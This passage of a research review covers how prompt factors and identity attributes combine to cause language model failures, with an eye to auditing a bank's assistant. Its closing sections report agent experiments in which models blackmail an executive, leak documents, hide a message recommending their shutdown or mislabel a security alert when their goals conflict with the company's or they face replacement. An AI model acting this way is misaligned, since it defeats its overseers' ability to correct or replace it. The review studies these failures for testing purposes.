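The masking experiments show that a fairly small number of interactions can often describe how a model responds to changes in one short text. They do not show how factors such as language, format and time pressure combine across a bank's conversations.

Changing a request from English to Portuguese changes nearly every word, whereas masking replaces a word with a gap. Random masks also remove about half of the text, and few customers write messages like that. Masking studies also measure the model's score for its original answer rather than its failure rate.

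A deployment can also have many important interactions even if each text has few. If each of 1,000 conversations has 100 important interactions and few are shared between conversations, the deployment has close to 100,000. Some of these may be different wordings of the same situational factor, as in the trolley puzzle, but we can't tell which by masking one conversation at a time.

The mathematics of SPEX carries over to situational factors. The bank can treat each of its twelve factors as SPEX treats a word, run a random selection of configurations and fit a sparse Walsh expansion to the failures. To test heredity rather than assume it, the analysis must include interactions between factors that have no main effects. Experiments that vary prompt cues directly and report how much variance each order explains are better evidence about situational factors than experiments that mask words.

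## Experiments on prompt format, wording and settings

Testers can vary complete, readable prompts instead of deleting words from a text, as masking studies do. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting, using a grammar they wrote to generate equivalent layouts for a task. One layout might put a colon after the labels "Passage" and "Answer", while another writes the labels in capitals and puts each on its own line. The factors are the separator after each label, the capitalization, the spacing between fields and the numbering style of any answer options.

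For each of 53 tasks, they tested ten random layouts and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy of the best layout minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A spread does not separate main effects from interactions, because either one bad separator or a bad combination of separator and capitalization could cause it. The experiment does show an interaction between layout and model. In 14% of the cases where LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points with one layout, the other model led by at least two points with a different layout, so a bank that switches models can't assume that its old layout is still a good one.

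Newer models are still sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) examined the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. One simple change to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B-instruct's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 14.2%. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that performance falls further as testers add more changes of one kind, such as typos. To learn how different kinds of change combine, testers have to apply them together as well as separately.

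*DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) crossed five factors in multiple-choice questions: six numbering styles, seven separators, six orders of the answer options, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and zero or five worked examples. This gives 6,552 prompts for each of 7,800 questions. Five open models with one to eight billion parameters produced more than 250 million answers.

The researchers used these data to compare ways of finding a good prompt without worked examples from a limited sample. One method chooses the best value of each factor separately, averaging over the others. It did about as well as a linear regression, and it beat picking the best prompt in the sample until the sample reached tens of millions of answers. If the factors interacted strongly, values chosen separately would often work badly together. But the comparison also favors additive methods because they have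 less to estimate. An additive model describes all 3,276 prompts without examples using 29 numbers, whereas picking the best observed prompt relies on a separate noisy estimate for each one. The result shows that main effects are a useful guide, but it doesn't rule out moderate interactions. The data are public and cover every combination, so anyone can calculate the share of variance at each order.

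Habba and colleagues also found that worked examples make models less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, so the examples interact with the other factors. In the most extreme result, the accuracy of one model, OLMo, ranged from 1% to 99% on a common-sense test. A tendency to choose the first option could explain the high end of that range, because one of the six answer orders always puts the correct option first.

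### Adding up weak cues

The most detailed measurements of interaction order in prompts come from Boix-Adsera and Tessler, whose rewritten stories reversed a model's answer to a moral question. Each of their prompts starts with irrelevant text with several slots, and they fill each slot from a fixed set of options.

| Irrelevant text | Slots | Options per slot |
|---|---|---|
| List of animals | 10 | 200 |
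| Story with paraphrased sentences | 20 | 10 |
| Story with typos | 20 | 6 |
| Technical record in JSON | 12 | 6 |

The text comes before one of three questions: whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, and whether the model is conscious. This gives 12 settings. For each setting, the researchers ran 12,000 random prompts on each of 16 models that answer without reasoning first. They took the log-odds of the two answers from the model's output probabilities, so sampling answers added no noise.

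They then fitted an additive model:

log-odds = β₀ + β₁(s₁) + β₂(s₂) + … + β_L(s_L),

where L is the number of slots and βᵢ(sᵢ) is the estimated effect of putting option sᵢ in slot i. On prompts that they had left out of the fit, the model explained a median of 75% of the variance. In nine out of ten cases, the figure was between 54% and 93%. It was lower on average for typos and higher for JSON records. The unexplained variance comes from interactions and from errors in the estimated effects. Those errors can matter for the animal lists, because each animal appears in a given position in only about 60 of the 12,000 prompts.

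A smaller experiment avoided estimation errors by running every possible list. Each of ten slots held one of two animals, which gave 1,024 lists, and the researchers calculated the full Walsh expansion of the log-odds. They repeated this 16 times with new animals. In Qwen2.5-7B, main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance on average, and main effects and pairs together accounted for 96.8%, compared with 95.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Lists of 12 and 14 animals gave similar results, and main effects also dominated when each slot held a sentence or its paraphrase.

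The experiment covered every list, so its results also limit how strong a hidden high-order trigger could be. If one list of ten animals shifted the log-odds by five standard deviations more than expected from its smaller combinations, that jump in one of 1,024 lists would add 25/1,024, or 2.4%, to the variance. The added variance would be spread evenly over the 1,023 subsets of the ten slots, 176 of which contain seven or more slots. Orders seven to ten would then account for about 0.4% of the variance. The average in Qwen2.5-7B was 0.04%, so jumps this large cannot have been common in the lists tested.

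### How small effects reverse an answer

With an additive model, a tester can find extreme prompts simply by choosing the option with the highest estimated effect in every slot, or the lowest. The combined effect can be much larger than anything in a random sample. If each of L slots has two options that move the log-odds up or down by b, most of the movements cancel in a random prompt, and the standard deviation is b√L. In the two extreme prompts all the movements add up, so the prompts are 2bL apart. The ratio of this gap to the standard deviation is 2√L, which is 6.3 for ten slots and 8.9 for twenty. Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured an average ratio of about ten, with slots that had at least six options.

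Qwen2.5-32B almost never answered "yes" to the moral question after a list that began with a snow leopard, an arctic fox and a guinea pig, but almost always did after one that began with a wasp, a rat and a viper. Typos alone raised Qwen3-8B's rate of "yes" answers from 0% to 97%.

The researchers also checked whether one strong cue was responsible for the gap between the extreme prompts. If slot i contributes gᵢ to this gap, the effective number of slots is (Σgᵢ)²/Σgᵢ². This equals L, the total number of slots, if all contribute equally, and 1 if only one contributes. It was 9.3 out of 10 for the animals above and 16.9 out of 20 for the typos. In one pair of JSON records it was only 4.0 out of 12, mostly because of a field called "priority".

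The trigger order can still be high when effects are additive. Paraphrasing the six-sentence story raised the log-odds of "yes" by 10.0 from a starting probability of 6%. If each sentence contributed a sixth of this increase, paraphrasing two sentences would bring the probability above 50%, three above 90% and five above 99%. The trigger order would therefore be two, three or five, depending on the threshold.

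Models that reason before answering were also susceptible. The researchers had to sample these models' answers instead of reading the probabilities, so they estimated the effects with logistic regression and then tested each extreme prompt by sampling 100 new responses.

| Model | Irrelevant text | Answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | animals | it is conscious | 0% | 100% |
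| Gemini 3 Flash | animals | it prefers 5 | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | typos | causing one harm is right | 31% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | themes of an essay collection | causing one harm is not right | 8% | 76% |

The new responses guard against picking a prompt that scored well by luck. But the researchers favored settings in which random prompts already produced mixed answers, so the table does not show how easily irrelevant text can change an answer that the model gives consistently. They measured the variance at each order only in the two small models that answer without reasoning.

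Fifteen rewrites of the sentence around an animal list shifted the overall log-odds considerably but hardly changed the animals' effects in either of the two models tested. The surrounding wording and the animals therefore barely interact on the log-odds scale. Extreme prompts built for one model tended to push other models in the same direction, but this was reliable only for animals and for some of the paraphrases and JSON records.

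### Format, persona and urgency in programming tasks

Several of the bank's factors change what the assistant has to do, unlike animals and typos, which have nothing to do with the question. Jadhav and colleagues varied three instructions of this kind on 164 Python programming problems. The output format was free text, JSON or XML. The persona was a generic developer, an expert with 15 years of experience, or omitted. The urgency level was none, a request for care, or an emergency in which the user might lose their job. Five OpenAI models attempted every problem once with each of the 27 resulting prompts.

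For the eight prompts that combine all three instructions, the researchers compared the result with an additive prediction, which is the score with no instructions plus the changes that each instruction caused alone.

| Model | Solved with no instructions | Range over 27 prompts | Average gap from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 70.1–84.8% | −7.6 points |
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 75.0–87.8% | −4.2 points |
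| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.2% | 83.5–90.2% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.8–90.9% | +1.3 points |

The largest gap between predicted and actual scores was 12.2 points (85.4% predicted, 73.2% actual), for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The model solved 120 problems with all three instructions and 121 with none, though Jadhav and colleagues describe the gap as degradation. The prediction was high because JSON alone added 5.5 points and moderate urgency alone added 8.5, but the combined prompt showed neither gain. Across the eight combined prompts, GPT-4o-mini solved at most one problem fewer than it did without instructions, and GPT-4o never solved fewer.

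Writing Y for the share of problems solved, each gap (the paper's "three-way interaction") is

Y(all three) − Y(format) − Y(persona) − Y(urgency) + 2Y(none).

This includes pairwise interactions, so isolating the three-factor interaction also requires the prompts with two instructions, which were among the 27 the researchers ran.

The formula also counts the result for the prompt without instructions twice. If GPT-4o-mini happened to solve four fewer problems than usual with that prompt, all eight gaps would become 4.9 points more negative. The gaps also draw on the same six results for single instructions, so the eight negative gaps for GPT-4o-mini are not eight independent findings.

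The published tests allow a rough estimate of a gap's standard error, meaning how much the gap would typically vary with another set of 164 similar problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 136 problems with extreme urgency alone and 120 with the combination that had the largest gap. The reported odds ratio of 3.67 implies that 22 problems passed only with the first prompt and six only with the second. These 28 changed outcomes give the difference between the two prompts a standard error of about √28/164, or 3.2 points. The difference has weights of 1 and −1, whose squares add up to 2. The squared weights in a gap add up to 8, so its variance is four times as large and its standard error is about 6 points, assuming that chance variation is independent from prompt to prompt. If each prompt had used a different set of problems, the standard error would be about 9 points, because differences in difficulty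 would no longer cancel.

The gap of 12.2 points is therefore about two standard errors from zero, and it is the largest of eight. The average gap is 7.6 points, with a standard error of about 5. If the eight gaps were independent, that standard error would be about 2. The contrast between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini is 9.3 points, also less than two standard errors. The paper's own test of the 136 and 120 problems gave a p-value of 0.004, but it compared the best single instruction with the worst combination, which exaggerates the evidence.

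The additive prediction is much more accurate when it uses each instruction's average effect over all 27 prompts. GPT-4o-mini averaged 75.4% with JSON, 77.8% with the expert persona, 78.7% with moderate urgency and 78.5% overall. The prediction for the combination is 75.4 + 77.8 + 78.7 − 2 × 78.5 = 74.9%, which is 1.7 points above the actual result. For all eight combined prompts, the gaps lie between −2.2 and +1.8 points. These gaps somewhat understate the prediction error, because the averages include the results they predict. The larger deviations occur in the simpler prompts. The score without instructions is 3.4 points below the additive fit, and the score with JSON alone is 4.8 points above it.

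The result for no instructions cancels out when JSON is compared with XML. The average gap was about 6 points larger with JSON (standard error roughly 3.5). This suggests that JSON combines worse with the other instructions than XML does, but a repeat on more problems would have to confirm it.

The reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% of the problems with no instructions and between 77% and 92% with any of the other prompts. Adding single effects of 20 to 30 points each to that baseline would predict a score above 100%, so Jadhav and colleagues left the model out of their interaction analysis.

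### Components of a retrieval system

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the eight factors are parts of the software that finds documents for a language model to use. Each factor has two to five levels, so a statistical model with all main effects and all 28 two-factor interactions needs 232 coefficients. Because the experiment had only 167 configurations, the researchers examined one pair of factors at a time.

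Two of the 28 interactions remained significant for the quality of the retrieved documents after correction for multiple tests. Both involved the embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that the system can find similar texts. It interacted with enrichment, which adds context to passages before they are stored, and with reranking, in which another model reorders the retrieved passages. Each interaction was associated with 10–11% of the variance, compared with 16% for the embedding model's main effect. These shares overlap because the design was unbalanced, so they cannot be added.

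The researchers also found that the three largest separate improvements in retrieval quality added up to a predicted gain of 47%, but a system with all three gained only 17%. One likely reason is that the improvements overlap, since reranking already removes some of the passages that another change would have removed. But the combined system also differed from the baseline in other components, and the three largest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. Either would contribute to the shortfall even if the three improvements did not interact.

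The pattern was different for faithfulness, which measures whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The separate gains predicted a 28% improvement, and the best complete system improved by 32%. Choosing the best system favors a high result, so this does not prove that the effects add up exactly. In a follow-up, the researchers crossed five ways of rewriting the user's query with four ways of checking the evidence. Ten of the 20 combinations differed from the additive prediction by at least two points. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.007) but small, explaining about 3% of the variance left after removing the main effects.

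### Two experiments that leave interactions open

Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, tested a DeepSeek model on all 16 combinations of four two-level prompt factors: the position and precision of the role description, the length of the prompt, and whether it contained formulas. Every prompt asked for a proof of the same theorem in statistics, and the model answered each one eight times. The score was the number of required proof steps in the answer, up to six, minus one point for every thousand tokens used.

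The coefficient was 0.283 for formulas and −0.055 for the position of the role description. Yu and colleagues concluded that both effects were too small to matter, because together they fell below a limit of 0.5, roughly half a proof step. But they coded the levels as −1 and +1, so each effect is twice its coefficient, and adding formulas raised the score by about 0.57 points. The design prevents interactions from distorting the main effects, and the analysis treats them as a nuisance. It therefore does not show whether formulas help only in long prompts, although the 128 responses could be used to estimate this for the one theorem.

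In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) tested how 100 adjectives affect five models' answers to 285 exam questions. The study estimated a Shapley value for each adjective, which is its average effect over many combinations of the other adjectives. Malmqvist infers strong interactions between adjectives, partly from correlations between the effects of some adjectives across questions. In OpenAI's o3, for example, "academic" tended to help on questions where "active" hurt. But two adjectives can have opposite effects on each question and still combine additively.

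A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that an adjective's effect depends on its place in the prompt. Malmqvist tested five adjectives per model in a plain instruction and in a persona, such as an "extremely academic expert". The persona reversed the direction of the effect in ten of the 25 cases marked in the results, although the number given in the text is nine. If the reversals are real, they are crossover interactions. But several of the effects are tiny. All three reversals in o3 involve accuracy changes of 0.2 points or less, so chance could easily have produced them.

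### Why the experiments disagree

The scale explains only part of the disagreement. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used log-odds, and their extreme prompts moved some answers from almost 0% to almost 100%. In percentage points, the same data would show large interactions because of floor and ceiling effects. But changing the scale makes little difference to Jadhav and colleagues' largest gap. Adding the separate effects of JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency predicts 84.8% on the log-odds scale and 85.4% in percentage points, both far above the observed 73.2%. Using average effects instead of effects measured from one starting point changes the prediction much more, to 74.9%.

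How factors interact probably also depends on their type. Components of a retrieval system can overlap, since two filters cannot remove the same passage twice. Instructions can compete, since a model writing code inside JSON has to handle special characters while solving the problem. An irrelevant animal neither duplicates another factor's function nor gives the model extra work, so the near-additive results for animals are weak evidence about the bank's output format or tool access. Those results also come from one-word choices between two answers, whereas disclosing account details may take several steps.

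Averaging over questions can hide interactions. If half of the bank's requests fail only when the user and the system prompt use the same language, and the other half fail only when the languages differ, the failure rate is 50% in every configuration. The average shows no effect, although each request has a failure of order two.

Failures that need two conditions can also look like two main effects. Suppose requests have safety margins spread evenly between 0 and 10, time pressure and JSON each use up one unit, and a request fails when its margin is gone. The failure rate is 0% with neither condition, 10% with either one and 20% with both, so the effects are additive. Yet the requests with margins between 1 and 2, a tenth of the total, fail only when both conditions are present.

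Accuracy in the programming and multiple-choice experiments is an average of this kind, but Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted a separate model to each question, so their additive results do not come from averaging over questions. To find the trigger orders of individual failures, the bank should run the same requests in every configuration it tests and record each request's outcome.

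## Bias that appears only for combined identities

Research on social bias, where the factors are attributes such as race and gender, includes one of the few experiments to record, text by text, whether a failure needs one change or two. Such tests draw on intersectionality, a term the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced in 1989. Crenshaw argued that looking at race or sex alone misses the experience of Black women, which is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) turns this into the testable claim that a model's treatment of a combination of identities differs from what the separate effects of those identities predict.

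Suppose the bank is choosing between two models that select job applicants for interview, and finds these selection rates:

| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 37% | 36% | 33% |
| Model B | 40% | 39% | 38% | 33% |

Both models treat Black women worst. In model A, the separate gaps of 3 and 4 percentage points add up to the full gap of 7 points, so race and gender do not interact on this scale. In model B, the separate gaps of 1 and 2 points predict a rate of 37% for Black women, and the remaining 4 points of the gap come from an interaction between race and gender.

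Many audits call a result intersectional if a group fares worse than each of its attributes alone would suggest. Both models meet that criterion. Rahul and colleagues tested the criterion on 150 artificial datasets, each with 738 subgroups and no interactions, and it wrongly flagged an average of 66 subgroups per dataset. Their alternative, which compares each subgroup with the prediction of an additive regression, wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 per dataset. This method made more errors when they rounded the answers to a questionnaire scale, because rounding creates interactions.

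They then asked 13 open models to fill in 82 questionnaire items about each of 10,000 invented Indian people. On average, the additive comparison flagged 3.0% of the 738 pairs of identities, while the usual criterion flagged 7.1%. The interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation was the largest in every model. A follow-up that changed the identities of the same invented person confirmed this, and also found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the models. However, the direction of the interactions depended on the wording of the prompt, and the study measured what models attribute to people, such as anxiety, rather than how they treat them.

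### Swapping one or two words

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) measured trigger order more directly in *HINTER*. Their tool, HInter, searches existing texts for words related to race, gender or body and replaces them using a dictionary of word pairs taken from annotated social media posts. If a text contains words for two of these attributes, the tool makes one version with each word replaced and one with both replaced. A version counts as biased if the model gives it a different label from the original. If the double swap changes the label and neither single swap does, they call the bias hidden.

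For example, GPT-3.5 classified a film review as negative. The label stayed negative when the tool replaced only "people" with "trans women" or only "British" with "Pakistani", but changed to positive when the tool made both replacements.

Most replacements produce awkward sentences, so HInter discards any version whose grammatical structure differs too much from the original's. This filter removed about 98% of 132 million versions. The researchers tested 18 models on four legal tasks and one task of labeling film reviews. Sixteen of the models were smaller classifiers trained for the legal tasks, and only the other two, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, labeled the film reviews.

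| Task | Double swaps that changed the label | Share of these that were hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of EU laws | 21.7% | 14.7% |
| Human rights violations | 11.4% | 18.1% |
| Issues in US Supreme Court cases | 10.6% | 18.9% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.4% | 28.1% |
| Topics of contract clauses | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| All | 14.6% | 16.6% |

The last column directly estimates the share of two-attribute failures with a trigger order of two, where the order is the number of changes from the original text. Most of the other failures need only one swap. The estimate may be slightly low, because HInter counts a failure as hidden only if both single-swap versions also pass the grammar check.

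The share also depends on what the tester counts, because one failing single swap can reappear in many failing double swaps. Souani and colleagues found 70,630 single swaps and 336,348 double swaps that changed a label. Of the double swaps, 57,160 had no corresponding single-swap failure. Counting each smallest trigger once gives 127,790 triggers, of which 57,160 (45%) have order two. But among original texts that led to any failure, 6–10% failed only under double swaps, depending on the pair of attributes.

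A hidden failure does not prove that the two attributes interact. Each may shift the model's score by an amount too small to change the label alone, while the sum of the two shifts is large enough to change it.

Some of the hidden failures are probably not bias. In another film review, the tool changed "cute" to "manly", which alters what the reviewer says about the film. A grammar check cannot catch this. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also changed their topic labels for about 90% of EU laws after a double swap, which suggests that almost any edit can change at least one label when a document has several.

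Such sensitivity to wording especially inflates the hidden share. Suppose identity has no effect, and every edited text independently has a 10% chance of a new label. Then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the failing double swaps would look hidden, because neither single swap failed. In the experiment, 14.6% of double swaps failed and 16.6% of those failures were hidden, so hidden failures made up 2.4% of all double swaps. Label changes unrelated to identity in about 3% of texts could produce all of them. Swapping pairs of neutral words would show how much to subtract, but the experiment did not include this control.

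### Race and gender in hiring audits

Hiring audits usually measure average effects rather than trigger orders. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They randomized the qualifications and used names to signal race and gender. They also calculated each group's chance of being hired if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, or about 35% of applicants.

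| Compared with white men | Score | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| Black women, if the effects were additive | −0.080 | 0 points |

The interaction in the scores is 0.379 + 0.080, or about 0.46. Black men scored lower than white men, but Black women scored higher than white women. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups were both Black, so this is a crossover interaction, which no monotone change of scale can remove. The average race gap was only −0.074 because the gaps for men and women partly cancelled.

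The interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. The average race gap was significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level, which implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the groups are equal in size, the interaction has twice that standard error and is more than five standard errors from zero. The evidence for the crossover is weaker, since the race gap among women, 0.156, is only between two and three standard errors from zero.

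The interaction is +1.7 percentage points in hiring probability. If white men have a 35% chance of being hired, the interaction is also positive on the log-odds scale, with the odds for Black women about 8% higher than an additive model on that scale predicts. The choice of scale matters little here because all four probabilities are close together.

A later version of the study added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

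But the pattern does not hold for every hiring task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models for a yes-or-no decision on whether to call an applicant. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.9 points and white applicants by 2.1 points. None of the newer models significantly favored white applicants or men. The study varied race and gender together but reported only the average gap for each. A race gap near zero, like GPT-5.4-mini's, could therefore be the average of opposite race gaps among men and women.

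Formal tests of the interaction between race and gender have given mixed results. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found significant interactions in two versions of Gemini (p = 0.023 and 0.029). Correcting for eight tests would lower the significance threshold to about 0.006, so neither result would remain significant. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no evidence of an interaction in recruitment decisions (p ≥ 0.21).

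In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They used five pairs of names for each combination of race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons with the reference groups was significant after correction. But each comparison by race averaged over gender, and each comparison by gender averaged over race, so these results do not rule out an interaction between the two. They tested only for an interaction between demographic group and question format, such as rating applicants separately or ranking them together, and found none.

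Audits of race and gender may also be a poor guide to other combinations. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports scores for 11 models on a benchmark of stereotyped answers. On questions that left the answer open, scores for race combined with gender ranged from −1.9 to 1.4, where zero means no bias, while scores for age ranged from 5.6 to 38.4. The paper notes that researchers have studied the combination of race and gender especially well, and developers may have trained models to avoid this bias.

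The gender gap seems to depend on age in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage that compared male and female versions of the same patient. Gemini 3 Flash gave women aged 65 or older too low a priority 2.13 times as often as men of the same age. For patients under 45, the ratio was 0.91. If that ratio is truly below 1, the gap changes direction with age, which is another crossover.

Combined cues can also produce a smaller change than their separate effects predict. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) put hints about a user's race, gender and age into conversations that ended with a request for films. Only 12 of 405 interaction contrasts were significant after correction. One of these concerned the share of Llama 3 8B's films that were associated with race. Hints that the user was Black rather than white raised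 this share by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by 10 points when they suggested a man.

With two sets of hints, the overall change in the recommended films was 28–38% smaller than the sum of the changes with each set alone. Part of this shortfall may come from the measure, a distance that cannot be negative. Any rewording may change the recommendations a little, and adding two distances counts that background change twice.

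### Estimating effects for many small groups

An audit with several attributes soon has many groups, some with few observations. Researchers who study health inequalities often use a method called multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). The model for person i in group j is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + main effects of j's attributes + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ,

where uⱼ is the group's departure from the additive prediction and eᵢⱼ is individual variation. Instead of estimating every uⱼ separately, MAIHDA assumes that they come from a common distribution with variance σᵤ². If the main effects are known, the estimate of uⱼ is the group's observed departure multiplied by

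σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²/nⱼ),

where σₑ² is the variance of eᵢⱼ and nⱼ is the size of the group. Suppose true departures have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and individual outcomes one of 30 points. An observed departure of 10 points then shrinks to 1 point in a group of 25, but only to 8 points in a group of 900. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide a real interaction in a small group.

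Analysts first fit the model without main effects to see how much of the total variance lies between groups, then add the main effects. The drop in between-group variance is the additive part, and the between-group variance that remains includes interactions of every order. For yes-or-no outcomes, they usually do this on the log-odds scale.

Additive effects usually account for most of the difference between groups. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a provider lay between groups. Age explained 48% of that between-group variation, immigration status 18%, and income, race and gender 5–6% each. These shares total about 82%, which would leave roughly 18% for interactions, or 4% of the total variation. The split is approximate because the researchers added each attribute to the model separately.

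A small overall share does not show which groups have real interactions. When Rahul and colleagues applied MAIHDA to datasets with no interactions, it flagged at least one subgroup in 73% or more of them. With 738 subgroups, a false alarm is likely even if the error rate for each is low. Researchers also disagree about whether the group estimates measure intersectional disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues question this, while Evans and colleagues consider the concern unfounded.

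Testers of language models can avoid some of these problems by inventing equal numbers of people for every group. Shrinkage is still useful if they have many groups and can run only a few tests of each.

### Whether an interaction test misses the point

A common objection is that intersectionality concerns power in society rather than terms in a regression. Webster cites Drage and Mackereth, who criticize AI vendors for treating race and gender as attributes they can isolate rather than as systems of power that shape how people judge applicants. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) describes the bias it measured in two early language models as intersectional only in a "narrow and technical sense". Rahul and colleagues likewise call their additive criterion a working definition rather than the one intersectionality theory uses.

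On a broader reading, model A in the bank's example is as much a case of intersectional harm as model B, because Black women face a gap of 7 points and separate audits of race and gender would show only 3 or 4. *Differences in mental health inequalities based on university attendance* distinguishes "cumulative" disadvantage, in which the effects add up, from "aggravating" disadvantage, in which they interact. Crenshaw's phrase "greater than the sum" fits the interactive reading better, but the criticism of looking at one attribute at a time applies to both.

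As the objection says, the absence of an interaction is not evidence of fair treatment. The interaction test is still useful for the narrower purpose of finding out whether separate audits can predict how a model treats a combined group. Even if they can, the bank has to consider the combination. If it tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, model A passes for race and gender separately but fails for Black women.

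Audits that use names also have a practical problem separating identities. A name like Lakisha signals both race and gender, and may also suggest social class. If the model associated the Black male names in An and colleagues' study with a lower social class than the Black female names, class could produce an apparent interaction between race and gender. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the class associations of names. Stating race, gender and class explicitly would separate them, but models may respond differently to explicit labels than to names.

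### Three or more attributes

There is much less evidence on larger combinations, and most of it does not separate interactions from effects that simply add up. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) compared how often text classifiers gave favorable predictions to different groups. For one model, the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's rate fell from about 0.83 for single attributes to below 0.72 for combinations of five. But five attributes that each reduced the rate by 6.4% would give a ratio of 0.72 without any interaction on a multiplicative scale. The groups also become smaller as attributes are combined, so chance alone makes the worst group look worse.

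*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) added gender, income, caste and disability one at a time to descriptions of students who asked GPT-4o-mini for explanations. The study reports larger gaps than expected from the separate effects. The penalty for disability ranged from 0.54 grade levels for students from Scheduled Castes to 1.06 for those from Scheduled Tribes, two groups that Indian law recognizes as disadvantaged. This variation is a two-way interaction between caste and disability, and is not evidence of a three-way interaction.

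Survey data give some indirect evidence against large high-order interactions among people, though language models could behave differently. In *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, Humbert (2024) used answers from more than 42,000 people about gender-based violence in research organizations. Grouping them by more attributes did not significantly change the share of variance between groups.

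HInter could measure trigger order for three attributes with seven versions of each text: three with one attribute swapped, three with two swapped, and one with all three swapped. A failure would have order three if only the version with all three swaps changed the label. Souani and colleagues consider this easy to implement but expensive to run. Their existing tests of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took about 14 days.

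## Experiments on unsafe behavior in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading a company's email and sending replies. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere gave models this kind of role and varied two factors: whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans, and whether the company intended to replace the model. They reported that either condition alone could be enough for a model to blackmail an executive or leak documents.

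If the bank tolerates no blackmail at all, a failure of this kind has a trigger order of one, even if blackmail is more frequent when both conditions are present. But that order holds only within the scenario, because Lynch and colleagues tested the two factors only in situations where a harmful act was the AI's only way to keep its goal or avoid replacement.

### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

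Järviniemi and colleagues varied twelve factors at once in their experiment and adapted three of its 11 scenarios from that work. In other scenarios, the AI could hide a message that recommended shutting it down, or classify a security alert as spam. They call such behavior "unsanctioned" rather than misaligned because many cases have innocent explanations. It occurred in 21% of samples, but the rate ranged from zero in many pairings of model and scenario to nearly 100% in a few.

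They analyzed the results with an additive model on the log-odds scale, like Boix-Adsera and Tessler's, in which each pairing of language model and scenario has its own baseline. The largest effects came from giving the AI a goal, making its goal conflict with the humans' goals, telling it not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. Of the significant effects of a goal or a goal conflict, 92% were increases in unsanctioned behavior. Whether the action would achieve its purpose had little effect.

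The experiment tested whether models behave strategically. Six of the factors, such as goal conflict and human oversight, change what a goal-seeking AI would gain from breaking the rules, while the other six, such as the date and the instructions about independence, do not. The first six, the strategic factors, accounted for slightly more than half of the explained variation, and their share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

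Although the statistical model has no interaction terms, the results show clear signs that the factors interact with the language model and the scenario. Adding irrelevant material to the scenario increased unsanctioned behavior in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the three Claude 4.5 models in a scenario where a user asks the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Without the conflict, these models almost always sent the email. Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of all samples, and about three quarters of the samples included the conflict, so its failure rate with the conflict must have been about 71%. The same calculation gives 79% for Haiku 4.5 and 19% for Opus 4.5.

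In this scenario, goal conflict is part of nearly every trigger for the three models. For Opus 4.5, it was usually not enough to cause the failure, so other factors or chance must also have mattered. The failure may be harmless, since the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. When Järviniemi and colleagues left out this scenario and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller in the more capable half of the models.

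### What an additive model can hide

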